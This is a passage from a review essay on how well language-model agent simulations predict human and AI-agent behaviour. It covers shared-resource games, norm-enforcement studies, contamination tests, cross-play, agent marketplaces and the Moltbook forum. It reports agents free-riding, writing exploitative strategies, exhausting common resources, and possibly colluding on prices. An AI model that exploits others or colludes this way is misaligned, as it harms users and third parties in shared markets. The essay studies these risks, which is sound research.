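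In one experiment, 540 agents from three model families drew supplies from a shared store in groups of four for eight periods. Some agents' prompts described payoffs that had no lasting consequences. Other agents started with a reserve of 50 units, used up 20 per period and dropped out if the reserve ran out. To last eight periods, they had to take an average of at least (8 × 20 − 50) / 8 = 13.75 units per period. In a third condition, the prompt didn't say what happened to the supplies.

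Afterwards, the remaining agents stated how much they would take for each amount that the others might take. The reserve changed these plans in two of the three model families. When others took little, for example, Llama agents with a reserve planned to take about 18 units instead of 30 or more. No agent in any condition planned to take the maximum regardless of what the others did, whereas roughly 30% of people were free riders in a well-known experiment that used the same method of questioning. Between 22% and 32% of the agents with a reserve went bankrupt, depending on the model family, although they could have asked for more.

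As Downes and colleagues admit, this experiment contained no real dilemma. The program granted every request in full, even when the store was too low, and it partly refilled the store after the agents had emptied it. One agent's greed could not hurt another, so there was nothing to free-ride on. The human figure also comes from a different game. The absence of free riders is therefore very weak evidence about whether stakes matter. The bankruptcies are more informative because they suggest that the agents followed a familiar story about restraint instead of the actual rules.

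The uniform answers could also result from mode collapse, the tendency of a trained model to give a narrow range of responses. All the agents in a condition received the same prompt, so the experiment can't rule this out. Li and Tao (2026) offer a third explanation in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, arguing that results often depend on the simulated environment, including who acts when and what each agent can see, and that many studies leave these features vague. If they are right, better environments should make the agents more realistic without a change in training.

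Bin Tareaf's results suggest that text predictors can free-ride. In every run, agents built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model ended up contributing nothing to the common fund. Since all of them behaved selfishly, the populations seem to lack internal disagreement.

As a better test, Downes and colleagues propose comparing three groups of language models in games where one player's gain can hurt the others: ordinary models, models that face lasting consequences during the game, and models whose training depends on those consequences. They predict that only the last group will contain free riders, conditional cooperators and punishers in human-like proportions.

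### Reproduce first, then predict

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) first look for the simplest agent that reproduces the results of a known human experiment, then use that agent to predict the results of a new one.

In the first case, one player sees another refuse to share money and can pay to punish them. A new player then decides how much money to entrust to the observer. People place more trust in observers who punished. Agents built on GPT-4o without personas all chose to punish, so trust in punishers could not be compared with trust in non-punishers. Adding personas created variation, and adding a prompt to consider what kind of person the partner is made agents trust punishers more. The prompt nearly instructs agents to produce this result, so the result is weak evidence that people reason in the same way.

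The agents entrusted 50% of their money to punishers and 41% to non-punishers, compared with 62% and 45% for people. The agents again varied much less, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points in the share sent to punishers, compared with 37 for people. The personas were enough to make some agents stop punishing, which also supports the mode-collapse explanation for the uniformity in Downes and colleagues' experiment, but they did not produce anything like the full human range.

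The second case was a common-fund game in which players could gossip about each other and, in one version, vote to exclude someone. The same agents reproduced three of six human findings, and five after Cross and colleagues added a prompt about the best long-term strategy. A prompt about emotions didn't help. Because the researchers chose the strategy prompt by comparing the results with the human data, the five matches are partly a result of calibration. The revised agents still reproduced the results of the first experiment, which is more encouraging.

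Cross and colleagues then predicted that punishment would fall from 65% to 49% when nobody would learn of it, and that discussion before each round would raise group contributions from 35.8 to 38.2 points out of 40. They have not tested either prediction on people. Both are precise enough to be proved wrong, which is a strength, but their direction is not surprising. Earlier research had already found that people punish even in private, and that talking helps groups cooperate. Testing the exact numbers would be harder to pass than testing the direction alone.

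### Were the answers in the training text?

A language model's training data may include reports of the experiment it is supposed to reproduce. If so, matching the published result is like testing a model on the data used to fit it. Barrie and Törnberg raised this objection to a simulation by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, in which populations of language-model agents developed shared naming conventions. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli agree in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that contamination is an important problem but maintain that it doesn't explain their main results.

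Bin Tareaf tested a similar naming game in which pairs of agents, drawn from a group of 24, each propose one of ten names. Several models agreed on the first name in the list from the first interactions, which looked like they were recalling the experiment instead of negotiating. But every agent had seen the names in the same order. When each agent received its own shuffled list, most models took longer to agree and visibly negotiated, although they tended to settle on the same name as before. Bin Tareaf withdrew the recall explanation. The agents shared a preference for a particular name, which does not require any memory of the experiment.

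Changing the payoffs of a famous game can help show whether a model is recalling how the game is usually played or working out its choice from the rules. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Rejecting normally leaves both with nothing, but Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that the responder received 40 points for rejecting. To maximise points, a responder should then reject any offer below 40. Only one of the twelve models tested did so reliably. Another rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which is close to people's usual threshold in the normal game. A third accepted every offer, even 10. The models' answers about whether they recognised a game did not predict how they would play it.

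Contamination matters less if the only aim is prediction. An agent that draws on published experiments to forecast a new one is using relevant evidence, as an experienced psychologist would. Contamination is a bigger problem for claims that cooperation or a norm emerged from the agents' interactions, because the agents may be repeating an outcome described in their training data.

The best evidence of predictive success comes from games that nobody had published. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, generated 883,320 new games and built agents from theory-based instructions and human data from a few related games. They preregistered their experiments and had people play 1,500 of the new games, chosen at random. On average, the agents predicted people's initial choices better than each game's equilibrium, ordinary language-model agents, and a standard model in which people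 think only a few steps ahead. In a few other new games, the agents also beat predictions from the most relevant published human data.

This is a success on unseen human data, and because the games were a random sample, it applies to a clearly defined set of situations. Other results are more mixed. According to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), models have predicted the outcomes of economic field experiments, but less reliably where gender, ethnicity or social norms were involved. Taillandier and colleagues consider precise forecasts from unmodified language models unsupported. Manning and Horton's finding doesn't contradict them, because their successful agents were built with human data.

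Their result concerns initial choices, and Bin Tareaf's models also came closest to people on those. Most claims about commons, norms and punishment depend on what happens after people have reacted to each other for a while. To test those claims, researchers could have groups of people play a random sample of new games for ten or more rounds, and compare the agents' forecasts for the last round with those of a simple conditional cooperator.

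## What can today's simulations show about future populations of AI agents?

Language-model agents are unreliable stand-ins for people, but companies also deploy them as products to do things like shop on websites or answer customers' questions. A researcher who wants to know how populations of these agents will behave can put the deployed model itself into a simulation.

When researchers use simulations to predict how future AI agents will behave, they don't have to argue that a program resembles a human fisher. They are testing a few real AI agents to learn about later ones. But the tested agents may be out of date, and the conditions they were tested in differ from those of real use. The model, its partners, its owner's instructions, the number of agents and the people around them can all change between the experiment and deployment.

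### Models that last a few months

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six language models in groups of up to 256 agents. Asking a model for every move would have been too slow, so each model wrote complete strategies in advance, and programs based on them played 20 rounds. The researchers asked for 512 strategies with a "collective" attitude and 512 with an "exploitative" one, and let the models interpret these words.

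One of the three games was a public goods game, in which each agent keeps or contributes one unit per round and the group splits double the total contributed. Each agent earns 2 per round if all contribute and 1 if none do.

When all the strategies were exploitative, groups using DeepSeek R1 still did well, while groups using Claude Haiku 4.5 earned the minimum. In another game, which works like a fishery, groups without a majority of collective strategies came close to the worst possible result when they used Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5 Mini. They did better with two older and simpler models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B.

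Willis and colleagues conclude in the abstract of the February 2026 version that more recent models tend to produce worse outcomes when agents put individual gain first. The fishery results fit this, but six models from six companies can't establish a trend, because they also differ in size, training and whether they reason at length before answering. Mistral's strategies were also nearly the same under both instructions, and a model too weak to carry out a harmful instruction will look safer than one that obeys it. Comparing successive models from one company would better test whether newer models produce worse outcomes.

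All six models soon had successors, and later in 2026 *OpenSocialJax* tested eight newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, in variants of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules. In its version of Cleanup, for example, agents must discover which pair of tools removes each kind of waste. Five copies of a model played five trials of up to 400 steps under the same rules, and each agent could carry notes from one trial to the next.

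No model fully resolved either dilemma. In the river game, the researchers measured how widely a team shared the cleaning with the formula

effective number of cleaners = 1 / Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is agent i's share of the work. Five equal cleaners give a value of 5. If one agent does 60% of the cleaning and the other four do 10% each, the value is 2.5. This number fell over the trials for nearly every model, as agents saw others cleaning and left the work to them. Every team in the orchard game eventually ate the last apple. Opus 5.5 kept its orchard alive the longest, but after the second trial it did worse again. Its agents had concluded from experience that the others would take any apples they spared.

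In each game, each model played under only three of the tens of millions of possible sets of hidden rules. By the Wilson interval, a model that fails all three attempts could still have a success rate of up to 56%, so the result is weak evidence about any one model. The same failure in all eight models is better evidence of a common problem.

Opus 5.5 was the most cooperative model in these tests, whereas Haiku 4.5 had written the most aggressive exploitative strategies in Willis and colleagues' experiment. This contrast shows that a ranking of one year's models is little help in predicting how a company's next model will behave. It doesn't show that Anthropic's models have become more cooperative, because Haiku is a smaller model and was instructed to exploit.

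Forecasts made with older models are more likely to hold if they depend on incentives rather than on behavior specific to one model. In the public goods game, for example, a contributor gets back less of each unit contributed when the group is larger, whichever model is playing. This is a reason to expect that newer agents will also contribute less as groups grow. They may still find ways to keep contributions up, so anyone relying on such a forecast should first repeat the experiment with current models.

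### Partners from somewhere else

Agents that learn together adapt to each other's habits, and those habits may fail with strangers. Researchers check for this by cross-play, in which they match agents from separate training runs. If J(i, j) is the average reward when agents from runs i and j play together, the loss from meeting strangers is:

loss = average J(i, i) − average J(i, j) for i ≠ j

Suppose that ten populations, each trained with a different seed, learn which side of the road to drive on, and five settle on the left and five on the right. Drivers score 100 if they keep to the same side and 0 if they collide. Every population scores 100 when its own drivers meet, so the experiment looks like a perfect success on all ten seeds. But a driver from any population shares a convention with only four of the other nine, so the average score in cross-play, where drivers from different populations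 meet, is 44, which is 56 points lower. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs had a similar problem when rematched.

Melting Pot, the DeepMind test suite, makes unfamiliar partners part of the standard test. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) contains more than 50 games and over 250 test scenarios. Developers can train their agents in a game for as long as they like, but the test adds a background population that the agents have never met. It shows whether the trained agents keep cooperating when a few strangers join them, or, if the trained agents are in the minority, whether they can pick up the conventions of the group they have joined.

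Melting Pot's main score is the average reward of the trained agents. Agapiou and colleagues suggest also measuring what happens to the background population, because the trained agents may do well at its expense. A good score is still evidence only about encounters with the kinds of unfamiliar agents included in the test. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which introduced the suite, proposes adding newly trained agents to the background populations as learning methods improve.

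*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest that applied the same idea to language-model agents. Entrants prepared their agents in public scenarios, such as haggling and organising a strike, and the judges then tested them in new ones. The agents had some success at negotiation but did badly where they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. Entrants designed the program around the language model but did not choose the model, so nobody could win by paying for a stronger one. This made the contest fair, but it left out much of the variety that agents would meet in a real market.

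The mixed teams in *OpenSocialJax* had this variety, with a different model controlling each of the five agents. In the river game, Opus 5.5 detected that some of the others had stopped cleaning but kept cleaning anyway. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Opus one, though Opus earned much less than it did when teamed with copies of itself. In the orchard game, Opus stopped holding back from picking apples, and the mixed team finished them about as fast as the single-model teams of weaker models did.

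Knowing each model's market share and how it behaves among its own copies would therefore not be enough to predict how a mixed population will behave. One cooperative agent can clean a river for everybody but can't stop four others from picking apples. A company that tested only teams of Opus would have missed both Opus's disadvantage in the first game and the loss of restraint in the second.

### From groups of four to groups of 64

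Willis and colleagues also simulated how users might choose their agents. They started with 512 users, spread evenly across the six models and the two attitudes. After each set of games, the 64 most successful users kept their choice. The others copied users with high payoffs, and one in ten of these then switched at random. The researchers repeated this process 100 times for each game and group size.

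| Game | Share of possible gain, groups of 4 | Share of possible gain, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public good | 20% | 12% |
| Disaster fund, which needs half the group to contribute | 52% | 20% |
| Fishery | 73% | 5% |

Group size affected the results most in the fishery game. With groups of four, a collective attitude was the most common at the end of all 100 runs, and with groups of 64 an exploitative one was. The researchers attribute this to small groups sometimes consisting entirely of collective agents, which do very well and attract imitators. If half the population is collective, the chance of randomly drawing such a group is 1 in 16 for groups of four and about 1 in 18 billion billion for groups of 64. A pilot with a handful of agents could therefore give the wrong forecast for a large deployment, even if the models stayed the same.

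Larger groups also exposed mistakes. Some of GPT-5 Mini's strategies for the disaster fund assumed that players would take turns, with even-numbered players contributing in even-numbered rounds, although the instructions ruled this out. When the others didn't take turns, these strategies punished them by no longer contributing, and groups of 16 or more did catastrophically badly.

The simulated shift towards exploitation is a warning about incentives rather than a forecast, and Willis and colleagues treat their results as indications of risk. In five of the six combinations of game and group size, most runs hit the 200-generation limit before any choice reached the 75% share that counted as settled. The agents also could not communicate, and users faced no cost for switching.

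Agents may also do worse when they have more options. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which 100 customer agents looked for restaurants among 300 business agents. When a search returned 100 results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received, so a fast reply gave 10 to 30 times as much advantage as a good one.

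The older GPT-4o beat GPT-5 here, but the researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The deployed product might use a different setting, so a simulation can misrepresent deployed agents even when it uses the same model. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the harm from extra options comes partly from their market design, which could be changed.

### What owners want and what they notice

The users in Willis and colleagues' simulation can see how well others are doing and copy them. A trial with real goods suggests that this is harder in practice. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings in an office market. Each agent had a budget of $100 and instructions from a short interview, and nobody could intervene once trading began. The agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the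 goods.

Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market for comparison. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person's agent to run on either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus agents got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers than Haiku agents did. The median price in the market was $12.

The participants hardly noticed the difference between the models and rated their deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who were represented once by each model in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. If owners can't tell which agent serves them better, successful models will spread more slowly than in the simulation, unless reviewers publish comparisons.

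Instructions mattered less in the office market than one might expect. Agents told to bargain hard were no more likely to sell an item and did not pay significantly less. They sold at higher prices, but mostly because their owners had asked for more from the start. The market was small and friendly, so it can't show that instructions never matter, and in the public goods game, changing "collective" to "exploitative" had a large effect on Haiku's strategies. Owners give long and varied instructions, and even the layout of a prompt can change behaviour, so a simulation that changes one word covers very little of that variety.

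Evidence from human markets isn't a reliable guide to markets of AI agents either. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents to repeat classic experiments on the double auction, in which buyers and sellers both announce prices and trade when they agree. Human traders usually approach the price at which supply equals demand. The agents' markets approached it more slowly or not at all, and results differed considerably between model families. Rules that work well for human traders therefore need to be tested again with agents.

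### Watching a population of agents

Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and gave researchers a large population to observe outside the laboratory. Its agents soon appeared to found a religion, invent a private language and declare humanity obsolete. Many people took this as evidence of what AI agents do when left to themselves.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to find out how much of the agents' activity was steered by people. An agent left alone wakes up on a schedule, so its posts should be evenly spaced, whereas a person may prompt it at any time. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by the mean interval. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts in two weeks, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li classed as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li classed as influenced by humans. None of the six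 viral phenomena Li traced started with a clearly autonomous agent.

These percentages are rough. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability 0.25 each time, its score is √(1 − 0.25), or 0.87, which is in the ambiguous range. A single interruption can change the score even more. Moltbook went offline for 44 hours in its first week, and an agent with 20 four-hour intervals and one 44-hour interval scores about 1.4, so its classification depends on how the analysis treats the outage.

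Some independent evidence supports Li. After the outage, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that irregular agents had attentive owners, but not that the owners dictated the posts. An agent can also post on schedule about whatever its owner has chosen. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners' configuration files set an agent's beliefs, style and topics. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public traces alone can't separate human prompting from autonomy, which seems right for individual posts.

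The viral posts are weak evidence about autonomous agents because people could have written them. Li cites an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that a security flaw let people post directly as any agent.

The platform's operators also shaped behaviour. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) studied 1.3 million Moltbook posts over 40 days. Agents on Moltbook regularly download a list of instructions from the site and follow it. When the operators redesigned this list in March, daily posts halved. Advice to upvote good posts had no effect until the operators made it an explicit step in the list. A simulation with the right models but the old instructions would have missed both changes.

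The agents on Moltbook had little real exchange with each other. Over 91% of those that started a discussion never returned to it, and only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22–60% on human platforms. In an earlier Stanford simulation, 25 language-model agents had formed relationships and organised social events. Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that those agents had goals, a memory and a social setting, whereas Moltbook's agents had no lasting memory and little reason to take part.

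*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found more social behavior. It finds that the agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of their communities and enforced them. But agents that download the same instructions may behave alike without influencing each other, so equifinality, where different processes lead to the same outcome, remains a problem even when observing a real population. A simulation that gives agents different instructions could help to show whether shared instructions or social influence explains the similarity.

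People also respond to what agents do. Four accounts produced about 32% of the comments in Li's data, with some comments posted less than a second apart. After the forum's operators stepped in, those accounts' share of activity fell to 0.5%. A simulation started from the early data would have projected a forum overrun by spam unless it included operators who could change the rules. Firms, customers and lawmakers will react to larger problems too, though often more slowly.

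### Early warnings and false alarms

In the 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues argue that developers test AI systems in isolation even though these systems will soon interact with each other. They sort the resulting dangers into conflict, failures to coordinate, and unwanted cooperation such as price-fixing. Simulation is useful because field data on these dangers arrive only after somebody has been harmed. Researchers can also give simulated agents instructions that would be irresponsible to try in a real market, and repeat the experiment with one condition changed.

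Critics can answer that artificial settings create problems of their own. For example, agents have less reason to hold back at the end of a game with a known last round. In Downes and colleagues' experiment with a shared store, Claude agents whose withdrawals had no lasting consequences took 17.7 units more in the final period than in the middle of the game. When they had to maintain a reserve, the increase was 6.0 units. A deployed shopping agent seldom knows which purchase will be its last, so a test with a fixed end may lead researchers to worry about behaviour that would rarely occur.

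Artificial settings can also make agents look more capable than they are. In *Magentic Marketplace*, some models came close to the best possible result when the simulation gave them the three most suitable restaurants, but did worse when they had to search for themselves. A developer who ran only the easier version might have concluded that the agents were ready.

A simulation needs less support to justify taking a precaution than to justify dropping one. For example, a $1 million precaution that would prevent a $50 million loss is worth taking if the simulated failure has more than a 2% chance of happening in reality. One well-checked experiment may be enough evidence of that. To justify dropping a precaution, developers would need good results with unfamiliar partners, careless or hostile owners, larger populations and the model they are about to release. This doesn't justify acting on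 every weak warning, though, because simulations can produce any number of them and precautions have costs.

Researchers do not yet know how often simulated failures recur after deployment. Companies that run personal agents could record forecasts before each release and compare them with what the agents then do, but outsiders would need access to company data that users may want kept private. The companies would also have to record any changes made in response to a forecast, because a warning that leads a developer to fix the fault would otherwise count as a false alarm.
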